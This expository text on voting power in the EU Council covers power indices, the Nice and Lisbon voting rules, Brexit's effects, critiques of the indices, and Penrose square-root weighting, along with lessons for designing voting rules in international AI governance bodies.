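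Until 2014, each government cast a fixed number of votes. Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter (2014), in *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond*, calculated how easily the Council could pass a proposal under each set of weights:

| From | Members | Votes needed | Decisiveness | Chance of passing if every number of yes votes is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 12 of 17 (70.6%) | 21.9% | 35.0% |
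| 1973 | 9 | 41 of 58 (70.7%) | 14.7% | 32.3% |
| 1981 | 10 | 45 of 63 (71.4%) | 13.7% | 32.1% |
| 1986 | 12 | 54 of 76 (71.1%) | 9.8% | 31.0% |
| 1995 | 15 | 62 of 87 (71.3%) | 7.8% | 31.0% |
| May 2004 | 25 | 88 of 124 (71.0%) | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| November 2004 | 25 | 232 of 321 (72.3%) | 3.6% | 29.2% |
| 2007 | 27 | 255 of 345 (73.9%) | 2.0% | 27.5% |

Decisiveness counts every combination of yes and no votes equally, as the Banzhaf index does. The last column uses the Shapley–Shubik index's assumption that near-unanimous votes are as likely as close ones.

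### Luxembourg's changing power

Under the 1958 weights of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, France, Germany and Italy each had 23.8% of the Banzhaf power, and Belgium and the Netherlands each had 14.3%. Luxembourg had none because its single vote could never change a result.

Luxembourg gained voting power when other countries joined. After Britain, Denmark and Ireland entered in 1973, its share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its share of the power rose from zero to 1.6%. When Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg's share of the power rose to 4.1%. Denmark's and Ireland's fell from 6.6% each to 4.1%, although each had three votes to Luxembourg's two.

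This happened because the seven larger members each had five or ten votes, so their votes in favour always added up to a multiple of five. Under the new threshold of 45, the three smallest members could affect the result only when the others had cast exactly 40 votes in favour. Any two of the three could then supply the missing five, so Denmark and Ireland, with three votes each, had no more power than Luxembourg with two. This pattern ended when Spain joined with eight votes in 1986. Luxembourg's share of voting power fell back to 1.8%, while Denmark's and Ireland's rose to 4.6% each.

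Antonakakis and colleagues write that each accession reduced the power of existing members. Their figures support this for the largest countries but not for the smallest. Luxembourg's power, for example, rose and fell, and it is hard to see why any government would have wanted that.

### Why the Council became less decisive

The threshold stayed close to 71% for decades, while decisiveness fell from 21.9% to 3.5%. If governments voted by coin toss, the votes in favour would average half the total, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of half the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In 1958, the average was 8.5 votes and the standard deviation 3.8, so the threshold was 0.9 standard deviations above the average. By 2007, the figures were 172.5 and 40.4, so the threshold was 2.0 standard deviations above the average.

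As membership grows, individual votes tend to cancel out and large majorities become rarer. In 1999, Hosli forecast in *Power, Connected Coalitions, and Efficiency* that enlargement would favour the status quo unless governments lowered the voting threshold. To match the decisiveness of 1958, they would have had to lower it to about 59% for 27 members, but they raised it to 73.9%.

How serious this was depends on how similar governments' views are. In the last column of the table, the chance of passing a proposal falls only from 35% to 27.5%. Neither figure predicts how many proposals pass, because governments usually negotiate and change a proposal before voting. Felsenthal and Machover treat decisiveness as a rough guide to how long and difficult those negotiations will be.

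Informal agreements also made the Council less decisive than its voting threshold alone would suggest. Under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, a government could delay a decision that it felt threatened very important interests, and some people read this as a veto. Under the Ioannina Compromise, from 1995 to 2004, the Council was to look for wider agreement when opponents had 23 to 25 votes, just short of the 26 needed to block a proposal. Counting such a delay as a defeat would lower the Council's decisiveness in those years from 7.8% to 4.7%.

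### From Nice to Lisbon

The Treaty of Nice set the weights that applied from November 2004. Germany, France, Italy and the UK had 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27, and the others between 3 and 14. With 27 members, a proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes and the support of a majority of states. Any government could also ask for a check that the supporters represented at least 62% of the EU's population. This check hardly mattered, because decisiveness was 2.03% with or without it.

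Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and qualified majority voting*, concluded that the treaty's rule for 15 members would improve on the existing one, but that the two versions for 27 had "extremely undesirable features". They point out elsewhere that there were two versions because a declaration attached to the treaty contradicted the treaty's own rule. Real Instituto Elcano's *Is the double majority really double?* describes later complaints that Spain and Poland had too much weight and that the high thresholds would paralyse the Council. The critics included France and Germany, which had helped to design the rules. The fear of paralysis came largely from academic studies of voting power, so it relied partly on the coin-tossing assumption.

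The Treaty of Lisbon replaced the negotiated weights with a double majority in November 2014, although any government could still ask for the old rule until March 2017. Under the new rule, quoted in Felsenthal and Machover's *The QM Rule in the Nice and EU Reform Treaties* (2007), a proposal needs support from at least 55% of the states, and at least 15 of them, representing at least 65% of the population. If the proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72%.

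A group that blocks a proposal on population must also include at least four states. Without this rule, Germany, France and Denmark could block a proposal, because they have just over 35% of the population. On 2022 population figures, the rule stops 21 such groups of three, compared with ten in Felsenthal and Machover's projection for 2015, which still included the UK. It has almost no effect on the power indices, because there are more than 67 million blocking groups. It may matter slightly more in practice, because the largest states are more likely to coordinate than a random group. But three large states can get round it by persuading any fourth state to join them, even one as small as Malta.

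A proposal needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, so any 13 can block it, including the 13 smallest, which together have less than 10% of the EU's population.

Felsenthal and Machover put the odds against a proposal passing under the new rule at 27 to 4, a decisiveness of about 13%. That is more than six times the figure under Nice. Both of the rule's tests are fairly lenient. About 35% of all combinations of today's 27 states include at least 15 states, and roughly 17% reach 65% of the population. Most of the combinations that pass the population test also include enough states.

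### Who gained and who lost

The next table compares Banzhaf shares of power under the Nice Treaty with those under the Lisbon Treaty before the UK left. The Nice figures come from Antonakakis and colleagues, and the Lisbon figures come from *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018). Croatia's joining in 2013 accounts for a small part of the difference.

| State | Votes under Nice | Power under Nice (27 states) | Power under Lisbon (28 states) |
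|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29 | 7.78% | 10.19% |
| France | 29 | 7.78% | 8.45% |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 7.78% | 8.27% |
| Italy | 29 | 7.78% | 7.91% |
| Spain | 27 | 7.42% | 6.20% |
| Poland | 27 | 7.42% | 5.07% |
| Romania | 14 | 4.26% | 3.78% |
| Hungary | 12 | 3.68% | 2.76% |
| Denmark | 7 | 2.18% | 2.33% |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 1.25% | 1.81% |
| Malta | 3 | 0.94% | 1.79% |

Felsenthal and Machover had projected this pattern, with the four largest and six smallest states gaining considerably, Denmark and Finland gaining slightly, and all the others losing. The population test favours the largest states, and counting each state once favours the smallest. Medium-sized states benefit little from either. In 2015, Malta would have 140% more power than its fair share under the square-root rule, and Greece would have 17% less.

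By the Shapley–Shubik index, however, small and medium-sized states lost power, according to *Negotiating the Lisbon Treaty* (Varela and Prado-Dominguez, 2012). Luxembourg's share, for example, fell from 1.10% under Nice to 0.89% under Lisbon. The indices disagree because they are based on different voting patterns. If governments toss coins, the number in favour is usually near half, which is close to the required number of states, so one more small state often makes the difference. The count is close to the requirement less often if every number of yes votes is equally likely, as in the Shapley–Shubik index.

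Varela and Prado-Dominguez find it puzzling that the losing states agreed to a treaty change that any of them could have vetoed. They may have agreed because they lost only in relative terms. Felsenthal and Machover calculated that every state's raw Banzhaf index would rise, because a more decisive Council gives every state more chances to change a result. However, every state except Malta would lose some of its power to block proposals, and Felsenthal and Machover think governments care more about blocking proposals than about getting them passed. The gain in raw power therefore only partly explains why the losing states agreed.

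### What changed after Brexit

When the UK left the EU, every remaining state's share of both the population and the number of states rose. Even so, Kirsch and colleagues found that the eight smallest states lost voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index. Szczypińska counts seven, because Croatia's loss is too small to appear in every calculation.

The table shows how each state's share of voting power changed. The third column gives the result if the Council had kept its requirement of 16 states instead of lowering it to 15.

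| State | Banzhaf, actual rule (15 states) | Banzhaf, if 16 states were still needed | Shapley–Shubik, actual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +16.7% | −2.7% | +20.1% |
| France | +17.9% | −0.6% | +18.2% |
| Italy | +16.9% | −1.0% | +18.3% |
| Spain | +23.5% | +7.7% | +19.7% |
| Poland | +28.9% | +11.5% | +10.5% |
| Romania | +5.9% | +3.5% | +6.6% |
| Belgium | +4.1% | +9.9% | +7.3% |
| Ireland | 0.0% | +17.0% | +3.6% |
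| Croatia | −0.3% | +17.6% | +3.1% |
| Malta | −4.4% | +24.4% | −3.5% |

The small states lost power because of rounding. 55% of 28 members is 15.4, which rounds up to 16 states, or 57.1% of the total. 55% of 27 members is 14.85, which rounds up to 15 states, or 55.6%. This made the states test easier to pass, which weakened the smallest countries because they get most of their power from it. If the Council had still required 16 states, Malta's power would have risen by 24% and Germany's would have fallen.

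Poland gained much more than Romania, the next state down in size, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. Even in the population test alone, Poland gained 31% and Romania 9%. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of large states. When many members are of similar size, their possible combined populations are spread fairly evenly. But the EU has only five large states left, and there are wide gaps between their possible totals.

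For example, suppose a proposal is backed by states with half the combined population of the 22 smaller members. Even with support from Germany and any two of France, Italy and Spain, it would fall short of 65% of the EU's population. Adding Poland, with 8.4% of the population, would close the gap in each case, but adding a country half its size would not always do so.

Kirsch and colleagues say that gains on the Shapley–Shubik index rise steadily with a country's size, but their figures show this only roughly, since Spain gained more than France, and Belgium more than Romania. The index confirms a loss of power only for the four smallest states. Szczypińska found that no state lost power under the stricter rule, which requires the support of 72% of states, probably because small states' votes matter so often under that rule.

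Kirsch and colleagues also calculated how voting power would have changed if other countries had left the 28-member EU. If Estonia had left, Malta would have lost 12% of its power, almost three times as much as it lost when the UK left. If the Council had used square-root weights and a matching threshold, Brexit would have given every remaining state about 9% more power.

### The next exit or accession

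A further exit would have the opposite effect. With 26 members, the Council would still need 15 states, because 55% of 26 is 14.3. Petróczy and Csató cite calculations showing that this would help small countries and harm large ones. The table shows how the requirement changes with the number of members.

| Members | 55% of members | States needed | Share of members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 14.30 | 15 | 57.7% |
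| 27 | 14.85 | 15 | 55.6% |
| 28 | 15.40 | 16 | 57.1% |
| 29 | 15.95 | 16 | 55.2% |
| 30 | 16.50 | 17 | 56.7% |
| 31 | 17.05 | 18 | 58.1% |

If membership fell to 25, 55% of the states would round up to 14, but the treaty's minimum of 15 would apply. A decision would then need the support of 60% of the states, which would help small countries even more.

Even a small new member can change the balance between large and small states. Kirsch and colleagues tested what would happen if an independent Scotland, with about five million people, joined the 27 remaining states. The number of states required would rise to 16, Germany would lose 11% of its power, and Malta would gain 14%. A 29th member would not raise the requirement again, so large states have a reason to prefer that countries join in pairs. A very large new member would also take power through the population test. Petróczy and Csató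 cite a calculation that if Turkey joined, the five largest current members would lose almost 20% of their power.

### What if the thresholds changed?

Petróczy and Csató calculated every state's Shapley–Shubik index for population thresholds from 51% to 80% and state thresholds from 11 to 20. Under the current rule, Germany has 18.6% of the population and 17.9% of the power. Poland has 8.4% of the population and 6.8% of the power, while Malta has 0.12% and 0.83%. Twenty of the 27 states have a larger share of the power than of the population, but together they have only a quarter of the EU's people.

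Raising the population threshold usually increases Germany's voting power, and raising the number of states required increases Malta's. Neither change has much effect on the Netherlands or Romania, which each have about 4% of the population. If the rule requires 15 states, Poland's power rises, levels off, rises again and then falls as the population threshold goes up. Petróczy and Csató suggest this is because no other state is close to Poland in size, so it is hard to replace in a winning group.

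The Council's decisiveness, the share of all possible combinations of member states that can pass a proposal, is now 13.2%. Any rule that required more than 68% of the population or at least 17 states would lower it. Requiring 17 states would do so whatever the population threshold, because only 12.4% of combinations include that many states.

In 2023, during a wider debate about using qualified majority voting in more policy areas, a Franco-German working group proposed changing both thresholds to 60%. Although this would lower the population threshold from 65%, decisions would be harder to pass because they would need the support of 17 of the 27 states. Decisiveness would fall to 8.4%, and power would shift strongly towards small countries. According to Petróczy and Csató, the working group had not examined these effects.

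Other combinations would make the Council more decisive with little change in relative power:

| Population needed | States needed | Decisiveness | Largest relative loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (current rule) | 15 | 13.2% | – |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | Poland, 2.5% |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Spain, 2.0% |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Germany, 3.2% |

The 61% rule looks the most promising. The 57% rule would let 13 states pass a law that the other 14 oppose, which would be hard to defend in a union of states. Either rule would require governments to remove the treaty's minimum of 15 states.

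Any rule more decisive than the current one would reduce the relative power of either most states or states that together have most of the population. That makes unanimous agreement difficult, though states might accept small relative losses in return for a Council that can act more often. Petróczy and Csató do not assume that more decisiveness is always better, since decisions could become less stable if more groups of states could pass them.

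Their two measures also rest on different assumptions. They use the Shapley–Shubik index because they think governments' views are similar, but their decisiveness figure treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If governments tend to agree, proposals have a greater than 13.2% chance of passing, and the differences between the rules may be smaller than in the table.

### Planning for enlargement and exit in an AI body

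An AI organisation that expects to grow should decide how its voting threshold will change as members join. The World AI Cooperation Organization went from 29 founding members in July 2026 to 38 in November. If its Council gave each country one vote and required a two-thirds majority, that growth alone would have cut its decisiveness, the share of possible vote combinations that pass a proposal, from 3.1% to 1.7%. A simple majority avoids this problem because the share stays at about half however many members there are. Founders who want a higher threshold could start with one and lower it in steps as the organisation grows.

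Rounding has a larger effect in a small body. Under a 55% rule, nine members need five votes, or 55.6%. Ten members need six, or 60%, and eleven need seven, or 63.6%. Two accessions would therefore make decisions much harder to pass, even with no change to the rules. The founding agreement could instead list the votes required for each number of members. Before signing it, negotiators should calculate each member's voting power with one member more and one member fewer, especially if a very large country might join late or leave.

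Founders also have to choose between negotiating weights and setting them by formula. According to Felsenthal and Machover, EU governments negotiated the Council's voting rule in 1958 and again at each of the next four enlargements. Under the Lisbon formula, they no longer have to do this, because the Council updates the population figures every year. In Felsenthal and Machover's projections to 2050, population change shifts power much less than the move from Nice to Lisbon did.

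Weights based on AI users or computing power would probably change much faster than weights based on population, so a formula would be more useful but also riskier. Felsenthal and Machover complained in 2007 that, as far as they knew, the EU had no uniform definition of a country's population and no binding procedure for measuring it at regular intervals. An AI body would need to settle the definition and the procedure for its own measure before the first vote, while no member yet knows which definition will favour it.

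## Do power indices show who gets their way?

The power figures for the EU Council are all calculated from its voting rule, without using information about what governments wanted or got. Political scientists and statisticians have criticised this omission, and economists have tested the indices against the EU's budget.

### Preferences and agenda-setters

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, gave two reasons for not using the indices there. The indices either ignore what governments and EU institutions want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also leave out procedure, especially who sets the agenda.

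The agenda-setter can matter a lot, as a small example shows. Three members of an AI council have one vote each, and two votes are enough to require companies to test their models before release. No testing is required now. The members' ideal testing periods are 2, 6 and 12 weeks, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. If the first member drafts a proposal that nobody can amend, it can propose 2 weeks and win, because the others prefer that to no testing. If the third member drafts it, it can propose 11 weeks and win the second member's vote, because 11 is closer to 6 than 0 is. Each member has a third of the power on both indices, whoever drafts the proposal.

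Defenders of the indices accept that the indices leave out procedure, but argue that they are suited instead to designing a rule before anyone knows what the issues will be. Garrett and Tsebelis replied in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* that the defenders treat all possible outcomes as equally likely, so their conclusions depend on how they divide up the possibilities. For example, the Council's calculated chance of passing a proposal under the Treaty of Nice was either 2.0% or 27.5%, depending on that choice.

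Leaving preferences out of a power index is easier to defend than leaving out agenda-setting. Founders can't know what members will want in twenty years, but they can write into the treaty who will be allowed to draft proposals. Aksoy (2010), in *Who gets what, when, and how revisited*, found that between 1977 and 2003, countries gained financially from holding the EU presidency at the time of budget decisions. The presidency rotates among governments, so its timing probably has little to do with a country's needs.

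### Are all combinations of votes equally likely?

Albert (2003) argued in *The Voting Power Approach* that the theory of power indices is a branch of probability theory that political scientists can safely ignore. He also rejected the principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities count as equally likely if nobody has grounds for favouring one of them.

Felsenthal, Machover and Leech replied to Albert in *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*. The philosopher Christian List also replied, agreeing that the theory makes no predictions that evidence could refute, but he saw it as a theory of measurement that can be useful alongside other theories. Leech (2003) argued in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* that the approach is more general than the indices Albert attacked. He also argued that it doesn't need the principle of insufficient reason, because an analyst should count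 every combination of votes on the grounds that every member has the right to vote either way.

*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) answered that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can treat every voter the same and still allow for people in the same region voting alike.

They also tested the coin-toss assumption on real elections. If voters tossed coins, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with 100 times as many voters would have margins a tenth as large. The best-fitting curve for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 implies margins about half as large. Elections to American legislatures and European national elections also showed much less shrinkage than the assumption predicts.

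Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swing from the presidential results and randomly shuffled congressional districts among the states. In this artificial data, margins shrank almost exactly as coin-tossing predicts. The coin-tossing assumption therefore fails because many voters move in the same direction at once. This failure matters most for the square-root rule, which depends on how citizens vote within each country.

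It applies less to votes between governments. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared the Banzhaf index for the Council with three variants based on empirical information. On average, the variants came close to the standard index, which suggests that the same governments do not side with each other on every issue. The coin-toss assumption may therefore be tolerable as an average over many Council decisions, even though it describes any single one poorly.

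### Voting power and the EU budget

The best-known tests compare countries' voting power in the EU's Council with the money they receive from the EU budget. Most of that budget is redistributed between countries, mainly through farm subsidies and funds for poorer regions, and the Council decides on annual spending by qualified majority. The budget is close to the fixed prize that voters divide in the bargaining interpretation of the Shapley–Shubik index.

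Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, studied countries' shares of the EU budget from 1976 to 2001. They attributed at least 60% of spending to power and the rest to official aims such as helping farmers and poorer countries. When they allowed for countries that vote together, power explained as much as 90%.

The higher figure deserves some suspicion. In *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU* (2006), Widgrén reports that he and Kauppi tried 32,768 ways of dividing the 15 members into two camps and ran a regression for each. A search that large will find some good fits by chance. France and Germany were in the same camp in 95 of the 100 best fits, as one would expect from their well-known cooperation, but many of those 100 divisions probably resembled one another.

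Widgrén also reports a simpler regression with 46 observations, one for each country in each period between enlargements. A country with one percentage point more power received 1.12 points more of the budget, which is statistically indistinguishable from the one-for-one relationship he expected. However, this regression leaves out need, and large countries tend to have both more votes and more farms. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015) reports that the figure was only 0.545 to 0.645 in Kauppi and Widgrén's 2004 regressions, which included farm output and income.

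Zaporozhets and colleagues extended the data to 2012, giving 575 annual observations, and used a statistical model better suited to shares. They also tried the nucleolus, the alternative measure of how members would divide a prize. The table converts their estimates into the effect, in percentage points, that a typical difference between countries (one standard deviation) has on a country's share of the budget. The adjusted columns account for the UK's budget rebate and similar compensation.

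| Typical difference | Shapley–Shubik | Shapley–Shubik, adjusted | Nucleolus | Nucleolus, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More voting power | +2.0 | +2.7 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Larger share of EU farm output | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Lower income per head | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.9 |

Power has either the smallest of the three effects or by far the largest, depending on the index and the treatment of rebates. Zaporozhets and colleagues prefer the nucleolus and conclude that power matters less than Kauppi and Widgrén thought. But the two indices fit the data about equally well in most of their models. And under the voting weights of the 1970s, the nucleolus gives the whole prize to the four largest countries and nothing to the other five, although all nine received money.

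Their results support the basic idea of measuring power, because both indices explained budget shares better than the number of votes did. But whether power or need explains those shares seems much less settled than the 60% and 90% figures suggest.

### Do votes bring money?

A correlation between votes and money doesn't show that one causes the other. Rodden (2002), in *Strength in Numbers?*, found that from 1977 to 1999, countries with more votes per head also received more EU money per head. He suggests that anyone building a majority will look for cheap votes, and a small country with many votes per inhabitant can sell its votes for a modest sum. But he notes that Germany accepted fewer votes than its size warranted to reassure smaller countries and show its commitment to integration. That commitment could also explain why Germany paid in nearly $13 billion more than it got back.

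The effect of need is just as hard to isolate. Governments negotiate the eligibility rules for farm and regional funds knowing who will benefit. Widgrén cites research arguing that France, which the Community could not do without, pushed hard to expand farm spending. Farm output may therefore predict a country's receipts partly because powerful countries with many farmers designed the subsidies.

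Luxembourg would make a better test, because its power rose in 1981 and fell in 1986 while it kept the same two votes. If power brings money, its share of the budget should have risen and fallen too. The regressions by Widgrén and by Zaporozhets and colleagues mix such changes with lasting differences between countries, so they can't show whether Luxembourg's share did.

Stronger causal evidence comes from outside the EU. After the US Supreme Court ordered states to equalise their electoral districts, counties that lost seats later received a smaller share of state funds per head, according to a study that Rodden cites. Because the court imposed the change, the same bargain is unlikely to have determined both seats and money. However, the study examined representation and did not test a power index.

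*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants held blocks of votes and bargained in online chat rooms, with most other sources of influence removed. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. This suggests that the two indices capture a real effect of voting rules, but an actual council also has the influences that the experimenters removed.

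The EU's 2004 enlargement showed how much those influences can matter. Using the Shapley–Shubik index, Widgrén estimated that the 15 existing members would together contribute €20.1 billion a year more than they received. The actual figure for 2005 was €4.0 billion. His model also wrongly predicted that Spain would be a net contributor and Sweden a net recipient.

Widgrén defends the index by arguing that it describes the long run and that 2005 was the new members' first full year. He also points out that the existing members had fixed the 2000–06 spending plan, which capped each country's receipts at 4% of its national income, before the newcomers could vote. That explains much of the error, but it also supports Garrett and Tsebelis, since the members who wrote the plan kept an advantage that cannot be calculated from Council votes. An AI organisation that lets its first members set a long-term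 budget would give them a similar advantage over later ones.

### Predicting individual laws

In *The European Union Decides*, Thomson, Stokman and colleagues tested rival models on everyday EU decisions, including some on tobacco warnings and student exchanges. In bargaining models, governments compromise or trade support across issues. Procedural models follow the legal sequence of proposals, amendments and votes.

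Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, report that bargaining models had generally predicted outcomes more accurately than procedural models. Voting-power analyses that included governments' preferences had done about as badly as the procedural models. These results count against both the indices and the procedural analysis that Garrett and Tsebelis wanted to replace them with.

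Schneider and colleagues then compared several bargaining models on 66 EU decisions to see whether information about power improved the models' predictions. They distinguish power from luck, since a government that gets its way may be powerful or may just want what most others want.

The rankings of these models are uncertain, however. *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* argues that, after accounting for measurement error, the main datasets on EU decisions contain too little information to tell the competing models apart. Such errors may affect procedural models most, and these models also depend heavily on correct assumptions about what happens if talks fail.

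Single decisions are also hard to interpret because governments trade across issues. Balado-Naves, García-Valiñas and Zaporozhets (2026), in *Bargaining over EU Budgetary Items*, studied the EU budget from 1976 to 2020 and found signs that countries accept less in one category in return for more in another. On average, the countries valued regional and other structural funds most. A government that seems to lose on farm subsidies may have traded its support for something it wanted more.

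### Bargaining when nobody calls a vote

The Council takes formal votes relatively rarely, as Widgrén notes, and most of its laws pass without any government voting against. Such agreement would be unlikely under either index's voting model. If 15 governments voted by tossing coins, they would all vote yes on one proposal in 32,768. Even if every number of yes votes were equally likely, as in the Shapley–Shubik index, they would all vote yes on only one in 16.

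Voting rules can still shape a unanimous decision, because negotiators know who could be outvoted. In the earlier council, A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes. If the threshold is 51, A needs only one of the other two and can choose whichever offers the better deal. If it is 52, nothing can pass unless A and B agree. All three members might approve the final text under either threshold, but B would probably get more of what it wants when the threshold is 52.

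A member that expects to lose also has reason to settle early, while it can still trade its support for a concession. The published vote then records the agreement but not who gave way, so a long record of consensus on an AI council would not prove that its voting weights were harmless.

A weakness of this argument is that it can explain both contested and unanimous votes, so voting records alone can't refute it. Evidence has to come from what members get after a rule changes, as in the American redistricting study.

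### What founders can use the indices for

Power indices are safest to use for finding unintended vetoes, hidden dictators and members with no voting power. This requires only a list of the groups that can pass a decision. Before 1973, for example, Luxembourg's vote could not change any result, however the other governments voted, so the objections about preferences and coin-tossing don't affect that finding. A member without voting power may still persuade others or draft proposals.

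Comparing how much power members have is less reliable, because the result depends on which combinations of votes are likely. The comparison is more convincing if the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices agree and the result holds when likely allies vote together. Where the indices disagree, as they did over whether small states gained from the Treaty of Lisbon, founders should not treat either as a measure of real influence.

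The indices can also show which members have a stake in a reform, but they can't reliably measure how large that stake is. A VoxEU column used the link between votes and budget receipts to argue that Poland had money at stake when it resisted the double majority. Its author declined to calculate how much, because that would give the theory "a false precision".

Power indices cannot predict a particular decision. To forecast whether an AI council would adopt a testing requirement, an analyst would need to know what each member wants, how much it cares, who drafts the text and what happens if the talks fail.

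## How much more weight should a larger population have?

India has about 240 times as many people as Singapore. If both joined an AI council with equal votes for each country, each Singaporean would have about 240 times as much voting power as each Indian. Votes in proportion to population would remove that gap, but on a council of India, the EU, the United States, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, India would hold about 60% of the votes and could alone pass anything that needs only a simple majority.

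Lionel Penrose looked for a rule between equal votes for each country and votes proportional to population. He wrote in 1946 that everyone would ideally have equal power in a world assembly, but he thought proportional votes would give large countries' delegates "too much power in relation to the numbers of their sponsors" (quoted in Petróczy and Csató). Under his rule, votes are proportional to the square root of population. This would give India 39% of the votes on the six-member council, compared with 17% under equal votes.

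### Where the square root comes from

Citizens vote on their country's position, and the country then casts all its votes in an international council as a block. A citizen's chance of changing the council's decision is therefore their chance of deciding the national vote multiplied by the country's chance of deciding the council's vote. Penrose wanted this product to be the same for everyone.

Suppose a country has N voters, where N is odd, and each votes yes or no by tossing a coin. One citizen decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. With three voters, the other two split evenly in two of four cases, so the chance is 50%. With five voters, it is 6 in 16, or 37.5%. If the number of other voters is 2j, the chance is

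(2j)!/(j! × j!) × (½)²ʲ

The first part counts the ways in which exactly j of the others can vote yes, and the second is the probability of each combination of votes. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation replaces n! with √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ. Most of the terms then cancel, which leaves 1/√(πj). Since j is about half of N, the chance is approximately

√(2/(πN))

For 101 voters, this approximation gives 7.94%, compared with an exact figure of 7.96%. The chance is about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and about 1 in 12,500 for 100 million. A hundredfold increase in voters cuts the chance only tenfold because the range of likely margins grows with the square root of N.

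To cancel this out, a country's power on the council must be proportional to the square root of its population, so India should have about 16 times as much power as Singapore.

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) reviews another argument, which applies to votes instead of power. When a minister follows the national majority, each citizen on the losing side cancels out one on the winning side, so the minister in effect represents only the difference between the two sides. If each of a country's N citizens decides by a coin toss, that difference averages √(2N/π). Giving each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population, with a threshold of 50%, then minimizes the average number of misrepresented citizens.

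They illustrate this with a union of seven countries, one with 49 million people, three with 16 million each and three with one million each. The largest country backs a proposal by 25 million to 24 million, and the three smallest back it by two to one. The medium-sized countries oppose it by three to one. A double majority with both thresholds at 50% would pass the proposal, because four of the seven countries, with 52% of the population, support it, even though only 39% of the people are in favour. With square-root votes, it would get 10 of 22 votes and fail.

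The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because square-root votes can also go against the popular majority in the same union. If the medium-sized countries each backed a proposal by nine million to seven million and everyone else opposed it, it would pass by 12 votes to 10 with only 27% of people in favor. The double majority would reject it. No set of weights always matches the popular vote, so the case for the square root is about how closely it matches on average.

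### The Jagiellonian compromise

Giving countries votes in proportion to the square root of their population does not automatically give them power in the same proportion, because power also depends on the threshold for passing a decision. In *Voting in the European Union*, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) proposed square-root votes for the EU Council with a single threshold of 62%. They found that at about this level, every country's share of the Banzhaf power nearly equalled its share of the votes.

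Their general formula for such a threshold, applied to square-root votes, is

½ × (1 + √(total population) ÷ sum of the members' square roots)

This gives 61.6% for the 27 members of 2010. A simpler version, ½ + 1/√(πM), depends only on the number of members, M, and gives 60.9%.

The threshold for passing a decision falls as members join, so enlargement does not prevent the council from making decisions. Decisiveness approaches 15.9% as membership grows, far above its level under the Treaty of Nice.

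Journalists called the plan the Jagiellonian compromise because it gave the largest countries more power than Nice did but less than the double majority would. Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, calculated that in a union of 27 members, Germany's share of the power would be 9.5% under the plan, compared with 11.9% under the double majority, and Malta's would be 0.7% instead of 1.6%. Every country between Spain and Ireland in size would gain. About 50 scientists supported the plan in an open letter to EU governments, according to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008). Some non-governmental bodies have also used square-root votes, including the World Federalist Movement and the International Mycological Association.

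### Poland's failed bid

Sweden argued for the square root in the treaty negotiations of 2000, according to VoxEU. In March 2007, Poland formally proposed it as an alternative to the double majority and threatened a veto, as Agence Europe's *Warsaw proposes alternative voting system to “double majority” in Constitutional Treaty* (2007) reported. Polish Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński said he would "die for the square root", according to RFE/RL.

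Few governments wanted to join him. Taylor (2007) reported that the Czech Republic supported changing the double majority but did not endorse the square root. Germany, which chaired the June summit and stood to lose most, kept the proposal off the agenda, according to DW. The summit's conclusions did not mention it. Governments kept the double majority but delayed its start until 2014.

Baldwin (2007), in *Stranger than fiction*, nevertheless called the result a Polish victory, because he expected that the double majority would never take effect. It took effect on schedule, but he was partly right, because the delay helped Poland. For at least seven years, Poland kept the 7.4% of the power it had under Nice, when it would have had 6.5% under its own square-root proposal and 5.9% under the double majority.

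This also suggests why the plan failed. Poland's arithmetic was sound, but other governments could still treat it as a bid for Polish votes.

### Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament

The European Parliament, whose members vote individually, uses a looser compromise called degressive proportionality. Larger countries get more seats, but fewer per inhabitant. The Treaty of Lisbon also sets a minimum of six seats per country and a maximum of 96.

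Penrose's argument does not apply to the European Parliament, where a country's members can vote on opposite sides and so represent both the majority and the minority of its voters. The case for giving small countries extra seats is instead that the EU is a union of states, which are equal in international law, as well as of citizens, who are equal in a democracy.

In January 2011, seven mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge to turn this into a formula at the Parliament's request. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, describes the result. A country with population p receives

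min{b + p/d, M} seats, rounded up

where b is a fixed base of five seats and M is the maximum of 96. The common divisor, d, was 819,000 for 27 countries and 751 seats. Ireland, with 4.47 million people, had five base seats and 5.46 proportional ones, so it would have received 11. Germany's total would have been 105, but the cap reduced it to 96.

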